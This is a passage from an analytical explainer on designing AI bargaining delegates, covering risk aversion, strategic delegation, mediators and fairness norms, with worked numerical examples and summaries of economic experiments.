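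Suppose the buyer will pay up to $1.1 million for the firm, but only if the seller promises to refund $120,000 if the firm's largest customer leaves. The chance of that is one in four, so the average refund is $30,000 and a risk-neutral delegate needs a price of at least $1.03 million. Nash's solution splits the remaining $70,000 equally, which gives a price of $1.065 million. A delegate with an α of 0.00002 dislikes the promised refund as much as a certain cost of $62,700, so it needs at least $1.0627 million, and Nash's solution gives a price of about $1.08 million. Without the refund clause, the cautious delegate would settle for about $1.04 million and the risk-neutral one for $1.05 million, so the clause reverses which delegate gets the higher price.

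The higher price mostly compensates the cautious seller for a risk that they mind more, so it doesn't make them happier with the deal than a risk-neutral seller would be. The higher minimum also rules out some deals. A buyer who would pay at most $1.05 million could buy from the risk-neutral delegate but not from the cautious one. Delegates that negotiate warranties, earn-outs or fixed-price work with uncertain costs will often be in this position. A developer who has tested a cautious delegate only on simple sales might wrongly expect it to be a soft bargainer there too.

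Another exception arises when neither side knows how cautious the other is. Osborne's *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model* studies a war of attrition, in which the two sides make incompatible demands and each waits for the other to give in while the surplus shrinks. More cautious bargainers give in earlier. But if some of the possible buyers become more cautious, some sellers are worse off. For those buyers to be willing to wait at all, sellers must on average concede sooner. The less cautious buyers can then hold out longer, which hurts the sellers.

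This reverses the standard result, and bold bargainers may even want to look cautious. However, this reversal applies when buyers and sellers come from separate groups. If both sides come from the same group, Osborne finds that when some members become more cautious, the less cautious members benefit. If buyers and sellers all used delegates built on one model but set to different levels of caution, the market would look more like the single group. Both versions assume that bargainers work out the best time to concede from correct beliefs about the whole group, which is a lot to expect of people or software.

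The standard result also depends on which theory of risk is used. Volij and Winter replace expected utility with Menahem Yaari's "dual theory", in which every dollar counts equally and caution comes entirely from how a person weighs probabilities. Buchak's formula works the same way when each extra dollar is worth the same. Under the dual theory, two risk-averse bargainers in Nash's model split the surplus equally, however cautious they are, because the agreement involves no probabilities to weigh. Their attitudes to risk matter only if both are risk-seeking, since they would then rather gamble for the whole amount than share it. The more risk-seeking bargainer then does worse, whereas under expected utility they would do better.

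But a developer can't avoid the losses from caution just by adopting that theory. If the delegate must make a single demand and weighs a chance p as p², it maximizes x × (1 − x/100)² and asks for 33.3, the same as the delegate with square-root utility. Its caution has a large effect on a demand that might fail, even though it doesn't affect Nash's riskless split. Volij and Winter also get very different results when they use a model in which talks may break down by chance.

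Even under expected utility, the standard result has exceptions in riskless deals. In economist Ariel Rubinstein's alternating-offers game, two sides take turns proposing a split, and each rejection delays agreement. *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game* solves this game for a broad family of utility functions and finds that risk aversion may raise a bargainer's payoff, even when neither side has private information. The standard result is still a sensible starting point for an ordinary sale at a fixed price, but a developer should not assume it holds for every negotiation.

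### What happened when people bargained

Experiments with people support the standard result on simple deals, but the effect of risk aversion looks small. *Risk Aversion in Bargaining* (Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker, 1985; final version published 1988) reports three experiments, and *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics* (Roth, 1986) describes how they worked. The experimenters first measured each participant's caution through risky choices, typically between a sure $5 and a lottery that paid either $16 or $4. They then paired more cautious participants with less cautious ones, and each pair bargained over lottery tickets. A larger share of the tickets meant a better chance of winning a large prize instead of a small one. If the pair failed to agree, each person received a third, fixed amount.

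Each pair played two games. In one, the fixed amount was higher than the small prize, so someone who agreed and then lost the lottery would have done better without a deal. In the other, the fixed amount was lower than the small prize, so any agreement was better than none. Theory predicts that the more cautious player will get better terms in the first game than in the second, so comparing the games tests the standard result together with Roth and Rothblum's exception. The results went in the predicted direction, but the working paper describes the support as modest. Roth's account compares the effect with others but does not quantify it.

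The comparison was with focal points, divisions that both sides see as natural places to settle. In earlier experiments, Roth and his colleagues had removed the effect of risk attitudes by giving each player only two possible outcomes, a prize or a lower amount. Standard theory then predicts an equal split of the lottery tickets, whatever the prizes are worth. In one experiment, one player could win $20 and the other $5. Agreements clustered around 50–50 when the $5 player did not know about the larger prize. When that player did know, a second cluster appeared where the $20 player got only 20 percent of the tickets, which gave both players an expected $4.

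A bargainer facing a risk-neutral counterpart would have to be very risk averse, with a ρ of 0.25, for risk aversion alone to move Nash's solution from 50 to 20. Information also affected how often bargaining broke down. Disagreement was most common, at 33 percent, when only the $5 player knew both prizes but did not know that the $20 player lacked this information. The $20 player had honest doubts about the other's small prize, and the $5 player could not tell whether those doubts were a bargaining ploy.

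Murnighan and colleagues also concluded that focal points mattered more than risk aversion in these experiments, where the stakes were a few dollars. Roth allows that risk aversion might matter more with larger prizes. For routine purchases, then, a delegate's sense of a natural split may affect the price more than its α does. The experiments are much weaker evidence about the sale of someone's only firm.

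*Bargaining with a Residual Claimant* (Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl, 2014) later found a clearer link between risk and failed negotiations. In the experiment, 48 students bargained in pairs over a sum that averaged €20. One student in each pair received a fixed payment, and the other received whatever remained once the sum was known. When the sum was certain, 4 percent of negotiations failed, compared with nearly 20 percent when it was equally likely to be €12 or €28. The researchers suggest that the students disagreed about what was fair, because those with the fixed payment could see half of the average as fair, while those bearing the risk wanted to be paid for it.

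The students who bore the risk were paid for it, and fixed payments shrank as the risk grew. More cautious recipients of the fixed payment also accepted less, in line with the standard result. Contrary to theory, the less cautious people profited most from bearing risk. Nobody could see how much an opponent minded risk, so the other side may have paid everyone what an average person would want, which is more than a less cautious person needs. A nearly risk-neutral company could benefit in the same way when its delegate takes on a contract with uncertain costs.

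None of these experiments measured what people believed would happen if talks failed, and such beliefs can lead to the same behavior as caution. In *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes*, Dickinson measured both beliefs and risk aversion. Participants first made ten choices between safer and riskier lotteries, then bargained with the same anonymous partner for 15 rounds. In most versions of the experiment, the outcome was uncertain if they failed to agree. On average, participants were risk-averse but too optimistic about that outcome. Optimistic bargainers were significantly more likely to end in a dispute. Risk aversion had no significant effect on disputes and showed only some tendency to lower earnings.

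Dickinson's worked example shows that a small error in the odds can cancel the effect of risk aversion. A bargainer has an even chance of getting 100 or 200 if talks fail. With square-root utility and accurate beliefs, the bargainer would settle for about 146. Believing that the chance of getting 200 is 54 percent raises the lowest acceptable settlement to 150, the same as for a risk-neutral bargainer with accurate beliefs. A delegate given this level of risk aversion would therefore bargain as if it were risk-neutral if it overestimated its chance of the better outcome by four percentage points.

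## Whether the delegate should be tougher than its principal

A principal can send a delegate who is less worried than they are about talks breaking down. Under Nash's bargaining solution, a seller with square-root utility gets a third of the surplus when bargaining with a risk-neutral buyer, but would get half by sending a risk-neutral delegate. Economists use the term strategic delegation for appointing someone with different preferences to change how the counterpart behaves.

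Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, trace the idea of using a tougher delegate back at least to Thomas Schelling's work of 1960. In their example, a proposer offers a responder either $1 or $5 out of $6, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. A responder who plays in person accepts $1, so the proposer offers $1. The responder could instead hire an agent, who needs no special skill, under a contract that pays only for refusing $1 or accepting $5. A proposer who can read that contract offers $5, because the agent has a reason to refuse $1. The responder gains $4, so the agent is worth hiring if the total cost is less than $4.

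### Claiming to be bolder than one is

The same incentive gives principals a reason to understate their own caution. Suppose a platform asked both sides how cautious they were and then applied Nash's solution to their answers. Against a risk-neutral buyer, a seller with an α of 0.00002 would get about $39,600 by telling the truth and $50,000 by claiming to be risk-neutral too. Crawford and Varian proved in 1979 that each side does best by claiming the least possible risk aversion, whatever the other side claims. If both do so, they split the money equally.

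*Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) shows that this result holds when the two sides divide a single good, they apply Nash's solution to the reports, and neither may claim to seek risk. Without the last condition, there is no single best report. Gómez assumes that a coin toss gives one side everything if the reports are too bold for Nash's solution to work. Then, if one side is risk-neutral and the other has square-root utility, any split that gives the cautious side between 25 and 50 percent can be an equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its report alone. A side that can commit to its report first can choose among these splits.

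When people bargain over several goods, they can also misstate which ones they prefer. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, shows that the outcome can still be reasonable. For a class of bargaining solutions that includes Nash's, one equilibrium is the division that would result if both sides had equal budgets and bought what they truly wanted at market prices, within certain limits.

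Exaggeration has no downside in these models because the two sides always agree. It is less useful in Osborne's war of attrition, where cautious bargainers do no better when more of their group are bold, even though opponents then think a cautious bargainer is more likely to be bold.

### When both principals choose

The buyer can send a tough delegate too. Suppose each principal chooses between a soft delegate, with square-root utility, and a tough, risk-neutral one. The table shows the shares under Nash's solution, in thousands of dollars, with the seller's first. Two tough delegates reach a deal only with probability p, while every other pair always does.

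| | Buyer sends a soft delegate | Buyer sends a tough delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Seller sends a soft delegate | 50, 50 | 33, 67 |
| Seller sends a tough delegate | 67, 33 | 50p, 50p |

If p is 0.8, a tough delegate gets 67 against a soft opponent, where a soft delegate would get 50, and averages 40 against a tough opponent, where a soft delegate would get 33. Both principals therefore choose tough delegates and average 40 each, although two soft delegates would have brought them 50 each. This happens whenever p is above two thirds, because 50p is then more than 33.3.

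If p is 0.5, two tough delegates average only 25 each, so a principal who expects a tough opponent should send a soft delegate and take 33. Each side wants to be tough only if the other is soft, so a principal who visibly chooses first has the advantage. If neither can see the other's choice, in one equilibrium each sends a tough delegate two thirds of the time. About 22 percent of sales then fail, and each principal averages 39. In this kind of equilibrium, principals do worst when p is close to two thirds, where they average about 33. When clashes between tough delegates are more destructive than that, principals send tough delegates less often.

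These figures measure only average monetary payoffs. A seller with square-root utility is risk-averse and bears the risk that a tough delegate fails to make a deal, so for that seller a tough delegate is worth using against a tough buyer only if p is above 0.82. If a breakdown costs an extra $60,000, p must be above 0.85 even for a risk-neutral seller.

The game also assumes that a soft delegate gives way to a tough one, but in Rasmusen's model a cautious delegate pushes slightly harder against a neutral opponent than against a cautious one. His figures imply that each principal does best by matching the other's delegate, whether that delegate is neutral or cautious (α = 0.00002). Neither principal therefore has a reason to choose a tougher delegate than the other's, although a mismatch costs only about $300 on average.

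*Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000) also found less demand for aggressive delegates than theory predicts. Owners of competing firms could pay their managers for profit alone or add a bonus for sales, which encourages a manager to sell more aggressively. Theory predicted that owners would add the bonus, but they rarely did. They were right not to, because managers on different contracts did not respond to each other as the theory assumed.

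### What the counterpart can see

A seller's switch to a tougher delegate gives the buyer no new reason to concede if the buyer doesn't know about it. Much of the theory therefore assumes that the delegate's contract is public. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai showed in 1991 that public contracts can even help both sides, by letting principals sustain cooperation that would collapse if they played in person.

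In the same year, Michael Katz proved that if nobody else can see the delegates' contracts, a game has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes with delegates as without them. Koçkesen and Ok note that most real contracts are private, but they argue that an outsider can usually tell whether a delegate is present. In the $6 example, a proposer who meets an agent with an unknown contract should offer $5 if the chance that the contract is tough is at least 80 percent. The high offer leaves the proposer $1, while a low offer would bring at most $1 on average. The proposer has reason to think a tough contract is likely, since nobody would pay an agent to accept $1 that they could have accepted themselves.

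This inference is much weaker for AI delegates. People use them to save time, so a buyer who meets one learns little about its instructions. Koçkesen and Ok also assume that the principal cannot renegotiate the contract once play begins, but the owner of an AI delegate may be able to rewrite its instructions during the talks. A seller who wants the buyer to believe its delegate is tough would need some way to prove the delegate's settings.

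Secrecy may also have advantages. *Opacity in Bargaining over Public Good Provision* finds that the responder benefits when delegates' decision rules are hidden from the other side, even when both sides delegate. The result concerns take-it-or-leave-it offers over a shared good, so it does not apply directly to a sale.

*Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) reports an experiment with a similar game, in which people did not behave as the $6 example suggests. In theory, proposers have no use for a delegate, because they can already make a low offer and expect the responder to accept. Yet proposers got a larger share when they used one, whether they had to or chose to. A hidden delegate was supposed to help responders, but those who delegated unobserved got a smaller share, because proposers thought the responders' delegates would be more willing to accept harsh offers.

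The proposers may have gained because people resent an unfair offer less when it comes through somebody else. In *Lying about Delegation* (2015), proposers could make the decision themselves while claiming that a third party had made it, and a significant number did. A buyer might likewise resent an unfair offer less from an AI delegate than from its owner, but these experiments used human delegates, and the buyer might just as easily see the AI as the owner's tool.

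There is little case for making a delegate tougher than its principal when the counterpart cannot check the delegate's settings. The principal bears the added risk that talks break down, and the counterpart may not respond to toughness it cannot see.

### Rewarding a delegate for failing

A principal can also create toughness through pay. Kirstein (2024), in *Strategic delegation in Nash bargaining*, finds that the best contract gives the delegate a small share of any deal and a large reward for failing to reach one. Kirstein's earlier paper, *Optimal Delegation in Nash Bargaining* (2009), gives the formula. Both sides are risk-neutral, the surplus is 1 and the principal gets nothing without a deal. If the delegate receives a share s of the principal's gain, or a bonus b if talks fail, Nash's solution gives the principal's side

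(s + b) / 2s

With no bonus for failed talks, the delegate wins half the surplus. In the sale, where the surplus is $100,000, a delegate with a 10 percent share and a $5,000 bonus would win $75,000, and the seller would keep $67,500 after paying the delegate. The bonus works because it gives the delegate less to lose if talks fail, and a given bonus has more effect when the delegate's share is smaller. But if the bonus exceeds the delegate's share of the whole surplus, the delegate prefers to fail. Kirstein's best contract sets the two equal, both matching what the delegate could earn elsewhere. If that is $10,000, the delegate wins the whole $100,000 and the seller keeps $90,000.

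The seller never pays the bonus in this model, because both sides know each other's limits and always agree. The contract works badly if the delegate knows only that the buyer's limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between $1.0 million and $1.1 million. With the $5,000 bonus, the delegate demands a gain of $75,000 and fails to sell three times in four. After paying the bonus, the seller makes about $13,100 on average, compared with $22,500 under a plain 10 percent commission. With the $10,000 bonus, the delegate demands the full $100,000, never sells the firm and collects the bonus every time.

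An AI delegate needs no salary, so a developer would instead give it an objective that counts a failed negotiation as a gain. A delegate paid 10 percent of the seller's gain, or a $5,000 bonus if talks fail, values failure as much as winning $50,000 for the seller. A developer could produce the same behavior in an AI by scoring "no deal" at $50,000, or by telling it that the seller's reservation value is $1.05 million. The AI would then turn down a last offer of $1.04 million that the seller would have been glad to accept. The method also depends on the buyer knowing about the false figure and believing that the seller won't correct it when talks stall.

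Even the direction of this advice depends on the bargaining model. Kirstein contrasts it with *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation* (Bester and Sakovics, 2001), which uses Rubinstein's alternating offers. In that model, the agent should pay the principal a fixed sum in advance and keep everything it wins.

### Agent design as a game

A principal chooses more than its delegate's attitude to risk. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz treat the choice of model, prompt and tools as a game among the people who deploy agents. In one invented example, two parties bargain over a contract. Each chooses either a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and the second party can also let its agent look up market prices with a tool. The tool makes bargaining more efficient but shifts power toward the second party.

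Each party does best with the cheap model whatever the other does, and the second party does best by adding the tool. With these choices, each gets 3.90. If both used strong models without the tool, they would get 3.91 and 4.23. A platform that banned the tool would raise the total from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second party would have a reason to oppose the ban because its share would fall slightly, to 3.85.

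Madmon and Tennenholtz also use data from bargaining between 13 language models, since replaced by newer ones. They treat the average results as payoffs and calculate which models two principals would choose. If the platform limits both principals to one company's models and also excludes one of that company's older models, their combined payoff rises by about 11 percent. If it allows the older model, a second equilibrium appears that is worse than having no rule. If the platform instead recommends a pair of models and gives the principals vouchers when both follow the recommendation, the combined payoff rises by about 30 percent, and the vouchers cost about a third of the gain. These figures are calculated from past results, and nobody tested whether real principals would follow the recommendations.

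*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) distinguishes two possible causes of poor outcomes in such games: control problems, where a delegate does not do what its principal wants, and cooperation problems, where the delegates work badly together. Either can come from preferences or ability. For example, a delegate may be more risk-averse than its principal, or may share the principal's attitude but misjudge the odds. Two delegates may want incompatible things, or may fail to find a deal that both would accept.

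Sourbut and colleagues prove that principals can fare badly even with perfect control over their delegates. They construct a game in which each delegate has exactly its principal's preferences and responds perfectly to the other, yet the only equilibrium loses almost all of the achievable welfare. In some games, delegates that each fall slightly short of their best response can also together turn an ideal outcome into nearly the worst one.

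A developer who checks only whether each delegate obeys its principal would miss much of the problem. Sourbut and colleagues find that preferences are easier to estimate from data than abilities, and their method for estimating abilities requires observing the delegates both alone and together. They do not study how principals choose delegates in response to each other. In their terms, a principal who delegates strategically chooses a delegate that matches them less well, in the hope of a better result against the other side.

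### Shared standards and mediators

A shared standard could stop principals from competing in toughness. In the sale, a fine of $17,000 for sending a tough delegate would make a soft one the better choice for both principals, whatever the value of p. But if only one side obeys the standard, that side is worse off than with no standard, because a soft delegate gets 33 against a tough one. Someone therefore has to be able to check both sides' delegates.

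When p is below two thirds, coordination alone may be enough. A mediator could toss a coin and tell one principal to send a tough delegate and the other a soft one. Each would follow the advice if they expected the other to, so no sale would fail and each would average 50. Above two thirds, the principal told to send a soft delegate would do better by sending a tough one.

A mediator can also choose delegates for the principals under a rule announced beforehand. Suppose it sends soft delegates for both principals if both let it choose, but if only one does, it sends a tough delegate for that principal. With p at 0.8, if one principal lets the mediator choose, the other gets 50 by doing the same and at most 40 by refusing. But if both refuse and send tough delegates, neither gains by being the only one to switch, so the mediator does not guarantee the better outcome.

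Language models used such arrangements in an experiment. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six versions of language models to maximize their own points in four games where selfish play hurts everyone. On a scale from 0 percent (everyone acts selfishly) to 100 percent (everyone cooperates), the models scored 7 percent without help. They scored between 23 and 32 percent when their partners changed but they could see each partner's record, and 59 percent when they played the same partner repeatedly. They scored 70 percent when they could propose and vote on mediators, and 80 percent with enforceable contracts for payments between players.

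When Tewolde and colleagues simulated competition by letting users switch to the more successful models, results under mediators and contracts rose to nearly 100 percent, while results without any such arrangement fell to 2 percent. But the games had known payoffs and only a few possible moves, so the experiment is weaker evidence about a sale in which both sides conceal their limits.

A mediator trained only to maximize combined payoffs can fail. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), such a mediator sacrificed one of the two agents, and that agent learned to stop cooperating. A version that also had to make participation worthwhile for each agent reached about 4.35 of a possible 4.5. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) proposes a mediator that is meant to help those who use it without making anyone worse off. That condition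 would rule out the ban on the price tool, because the ban left the second party worse off by 0.05.

Madmon and Tennenholtz consider two other objections, that markets may correct themselves as principals learn and that a badly designed rule could discourage useful new tools or hurt the companies that make them. They answer that mediation is not always needed and that researchers should work out when it is. They also suggest including affected outsiders in the model and limiting how much any party can lose.

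A mediating platform that earns its fee only on completed sales also has its own interest in soft delegates. It could present them as a standard that prevents breakdowns and impose them even on sellers who would rather risk a breakdown for a better price.

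## Which fairness norms the delegate should hold

A delegate with a fairness norm checks how an offer divides the surplus, so it will refuse some profitable offers that the soft delegates a platform might prefer would accept. In the sale of the firm, any price between the two limits is profitable for both sides, but only $1.05 million gives them equal gains. If both delegates hold a norm of equal gains, that price is a focal point and they can agree quickly. The norm also limits how far a counterpart can push, since the delegate will refuse a price too far from that figure. However, some of those refusals lose the principal a profitable deal.

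### What refusing a low offer costs and earns

Economists study such refusals with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder part of a sum and both get nothing if the responder refuses. The proposer can usually offer any part of the sum, but Koçkesen and Ok's $6 example was a simpler version with only two possible offers. Proposers usually offer 40 to 50 percent, and responders usually reject offers of about 20 percent, according to *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018). If responders cared only about money, proposers would offer as little as possible.

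A responder who refuses 20 out of 100 loses that 20, so refusing benefits the responder only if it leads to better offers. In one of de Melo and colleagues' experiments, people divided 20 lottery tickets with a responder that secretly followed a script. The responder accepted any offer of 10 or more, accepted 8 or 9 three times in four, accepted 4 to 7 one time in four, and refused anything lower. A selfish proposer who knew the script would offer 10 and keep 10, because offering 8 would earn 9 tickets on average and offering 4 would earn only 4.

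The same people also played the impunity game, in which a responder who refuses loses their tickets but the proposer keeps theirs. Proposers offered 8.27 tickets on average in the ultimatum game and 5.34 in the impunity game. The risk of losing their own share therefore raised their offers by about three tickets, but they still offered about five without that risk.

A delegate can discourage low offers without refusing all of them. Suppose the buyer's delegate makes a final offer of $1.02 million, which would leave the buyer $80,000. If the seller's delegate accepts such offers 62 percent of the time, the buyer averages $49,600, slightly less than the $50,000 from offering equal gains. Compared with always accepting, this policy costs the seller $7,600 on average, while always refusing costs $20,000. At $1.04 million, the delegate could accept 83 percent of the time and still leave the buyer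 no better off than with an offer of equal gains.

Either policy helps only if the buyer's delegate knows about it before making the offer. A company that buys from the same suppliers every year can build a reputation for refusing bad terms. Someone selling their only firm to a stranger usually can't, so their delegate should normally accept a final offer of $1.02 million.

### Five division rules

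Equal gains is one of several rules a delegate could treat as fair. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 hours on a shared computer. Each hour is worth 1 to A and 3 to B, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. If A receives x hours, A gains x and B gains 3(100 − x).

| Rule | How it chooses a division | Hours for A | A's gain | B's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Gives both the same number of hours | 50 | 50 | 150 | 200 |
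| Equal gains (egalitarian) | Makes the two gains equal | 75 | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| Nash | Maximizes the product of the gains | 50 | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Gives both the same fraction of the most they could gain | 50 | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Maximum total gain (utilitarian) | Maximizes the sum of the gains | 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 |

Suppose A and B divide 100 hours, where each hour is worth 1 to A and 3 to B, and A gets x hours. Equal gains require x = 3(100 − x), so A gets 75 hours. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain, which is 100 for A and 300 for B, so x/100 = 3(100 − x)/300 and A gets 50 hours. Maximizing the total gain gives B all 100 hours, because each hour moved from A to B adds 2 to the total.

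Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky can produce different splits. If B could use only 40 hours, Nash would give B all 40, but Kalai-Smorodinsky would give B about 29, because the most B could gain would fall from 300 to 120. Equal gains would still give B 25. If B later became able to use all 100 hours, A would lose 10 hours under Nash and 21 under Kalai-Smorodinsky, but none under equal gains. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) say that both equal gains and Kalai-Smorodinsky ensure that new opportunities never hurt either side, but in this case only equal gains does.

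The rules also require different information. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky splits don't depend on the scale each side uses to measure its gains. If B valued each hour at 300 instead of 3, A would still get 50 hours. Equal gains and maximum total gain require comparing the two sides' gains, so each side has a reason to lie about its own. Under equal gains, B could get 50 hours instead of 25 by claiming to gain only 1 per hour. Under maximum total gain, A could get all 100 by claiming to gain 4. A delegate that can't check the counterpart's figures is safer with one of the other three rules.

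If the gains are in dollars and B can pay A, both can do better than they would by dividing the hours to equalize gains. B takes all 100 hours, gains $300 and pays A $150, so each side has $150 instead of $75. Delegates should look for such payments before they argue about hours. They might still disagree about the baseline, since B's delegate could start from the Nash division and offer to split only the additional $100. That would leave A with $100 and B with $200.

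The choice of rule matters less in the sale of the firm. If both sides value every extra dollar equally, the first four rules all give a price of $1.05 million, and maximizing total gain doesn't single out any price because the total is always $100,000.

### When two fair delegates fail

Suppose A's delegate insists on equal gains and B's delegate insists on the Nash solution. A's delegate claims 75 hours and B's claims 50, but only 100 hours are available. The talks fail and both principals get nothing, even though each delegate asked only for what a reasonable rule would give it.

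Stastny and colleagues call this problem normative disagreement, meaning that the two sides use different principles to choose among deals that would benefit them both. It also occurs between people. In Roth's lottery-ticket experiments, some pairs split the tickets equally and others equalized their expected winnings.

Good intentions don't settle which fairness norm a delegate should hold. Suppose two players must pick the same option or get nothing. One option pays them 4 and 1, and the other pays 2 each. The first has the higher total, and the second is equal. Tossing a coin between the two options gives the highest product of expected gains, 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, compared with 4 for either option alone. If the options instead paid 3 and 2 or 2 and 3, every rule that treats the players alike would support the coin toss. Such rules can also exclude some bad deals, since none would prefer payoffs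 of 1 and 11 to payoffs of 15 and 10. But they can't settle whether to equalize gains or maximize the total.

Stastny and colleagues trained simple learning agents separately and then paired agents that had never met. The agents usually cooperated in two games with one obvious way to cooperate, but in two others with several reasonable ways to share the gains, they did slightly worse if they had learned the same rule and much worse if they had learned different ones. In one of the latter games, some agents punished a counterpart for trying to follow a different fair rule, which they mistook for cheating. These agents knew each other's rewards and could not talk. Language models can explain which rule they are using, although their principals may not want them to reveal the figures behind it.

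### Flexibility and its price

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose a norm-adaptive policy, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. In their version, the agent starts with one rule from a list of acceptable ones. If its counterpart seems to be following another rule on the list, the agent picks again from the list. It punishes only behavior that fits none of the rules. In one of the bargaining games, the two agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no rule in common. Results improved significantly even when just one agent was flexible.

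A rigid counterpart can exploit this flexibility. If B's delegate accepts either Nash or equal gains and A's delegate accepts only equal gains, A always gets 75 hours and B gains 75, half of what B would gain under Nash. If every counterpart learned of this flexibility and insisted on equal gains, B would average 75 per negotiation. A delegate that insisted on Nash would gain 150 from each counterpart willing to accept it and nothing from the rest, so it would do better if more than half were willing. A flexible delegate could also choose its preferred rule more often when it picks again, but then it would fail more often against a counterpart with the opposite preference.

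In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests a compromise in which a delegate accepts less than what it considers its fair share only if the counterpart also gets less than the delegate considers fair. In the example, A's delegate would accept a gain below 75 only if B also gained less than 75, while B's would accept a gain below 150 only if A gained less than 50. Giving 48 hours to A and 24 to B produces gains of 48 and 72, which meets both conditions and leaves 28 hours unused. Both do better than if the talks had failed, but each gains slightly less than it would have by accepting the other's rule, so neither profits from making up a self-serving idea of fairness.

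One reader of the post proposed reducing waste by giving each side exactly what the other considered fair, so A would get 50 hours and B would get 25. Another replied that a side could then exaggerate its claim without losing anything, because its payoff would depend only on the other side's idea of fairness. Yudkowsky's version avoids this with a small penalty. *Cooperative Oracles* later formalized the idea by giving each player a set of outcomes that count as fair.

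Leaving hours unused discourages B from asking for too much only if B can't get those hours elsewhere on the same terms. A firm can't be partly sold in this way, but refusing some low offers at random has a similar effect. Neither method is easy to defend when a failed deal would harm employees or other outsiders.

### How people's own fairness changes when they delegate

Principals may choose a different norm when they instruct a delegate than when they bargain in person. In two experiments by de Melo and colleagues with online participants in the United States, programming an agent made people more generous in their offers and less willing to accept low ones. In the first, 197 proposers offered an average of 7.22 tickets out of 20 through an agent they had programmed, compared with 6.39 when they played directly. In the second, 198 responders faced offers of only 2 or 3 tickets and accepted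 39 percent of them through an agent, compared with 62 percent when they played directly.

A third experiment, with 300 people, suggests that responders accepted fewer unfair offers through agents because they had to plan ahead. Responders who played directly accepted 60 percent of the unfair offers, while those who used agents accepted 45 percent. A third group had no agent but stated in advance which offers they would accept, and they accepted 46 percent. De Melo and colleagues think that people rely more on general principles when they have to plan for every possible offer.

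In the fourth experiment, 96 people sold mobile phones to a buyer whose offers, unknown to them, followed a script. The offers rose only from 30 points to 140, out of a possible 760. Of those who used an agent, 23 percent reached a deal, compared with 44 percent of those who negotiated directly. The agent users' final demands were also higher, averaging 484 points compared with 307. People who failed to reach a deal earned no lottery tickets. Waiting brought slightly better offers, but tougher demands did not, so the stricter norm left sellers worse off if they refused the last offer.

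These experiments also tested how people treat someone else's agent. Proposers offered 7.27 tickets to a human and 6.34 to an agent representing a human, but responders accepted unfair offers from both about equally often. The similar acceptance rates don't support the idea that people resent a harsh offer less when it comes from an AI delegate, at least when the delegate only carries out its owner's decision.

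De Melo and colleagues cite work by Grosz and by Elmalech that found the opposite effect on principals, who programmed agents to be more demanding than they were themselves, or to behave more as game theory predicts. The norms people choose may also be unstable. Mell, Lucas and Gratch found that people may change, often dramatically, which negotiating tactics they endorse after interacting with an artificial agent.

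Evidence from groups is mixed too. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) describes a game for six people who each start with 40 units. In each of ten rounds, each player can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account. If the account reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, they have a 90 percent chance of losing it.

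| Who played | People | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| People directly | 72 | 12 | 8 |
| Agents chosen from five ready-made types | 90 | 15 | 13 |
| Agents customized by their users | 48 | 8 | 7 |
| Three people and three agents per group | 48 | 16 | 11 |

Groups made up only of delegates succeeded more often than groups of people, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. Payoffs also varied more when people used delegates. An earlier version of the paper, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), reports that most participants wanted above all for the group to succeed, but that most would still prefer to play in person if they took part again.

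A larger follow-up, *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), did not find that delegation improves success. Its 460 participants played in 115 groups of four, with a target of 80 and a 50 percent chance of loss. At those odds, paying a fair share of 20 leaves each person with 20 for certain, while paying nothing leaves them with 20 on average, so only people who dislike risk have a financial reason to prefer reaching the target. In the first game, 42 of 71 groups using delegates reached it, compared with 37 of 44 groups that played directly.

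People who used delegates were at least as generous as those who played directly. When players could contribute only 0, 2 or 4 units, groups using delegates contributed more than groups playing directly but succeeded no more often. When players could also contribute 1 or 3 units, 91 percent of the groups playing directly succeeded, compared with about half of those using delegates. People playing directly could adjust their contributions every round, while delegates could respond to earlier contributions only in ways their owners had set beforehand, and many groups using delegates contributed too much or too little.

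All groups then played an unexpected second game. Before it began, people with delegates could see how the others had programmed theirs and change their own. They raised their contributions if their group had failed and lowered them if it had succeeded. In the version with three options, the average total fell from about 92 to 80, almost exactly the target, but many groups still missed it. Among groups that played directly, those that had failed contributed less in the second game than those that had succeeded. Reprogramming thus kept people cooperating after a failure, but it didn't make their delegates precise enough to reach the target reliably. A language model that can adjust during talks might avoid this problem, but these experiments used delegates with fixed rules.

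### Whether a delegate may be fairer than its principal wishes

Suppose the seller wants the highest possible price and the buyer's delegate has shown that it would pay $1.08 million. If the seller's delegate proposes $1.05 million because that seems fair, it gives away $30,000 of the seller's money. The seller should at least know about this norm and be able to change it. A developer might argue that a common norm prevents breakdowns and that gains and losses even out for people who buy as often as they sell, but they don't even out for someone who sells one firm. The seller should have the same knowledge and control if the generosity is a model's default that nobody chose deliberately.

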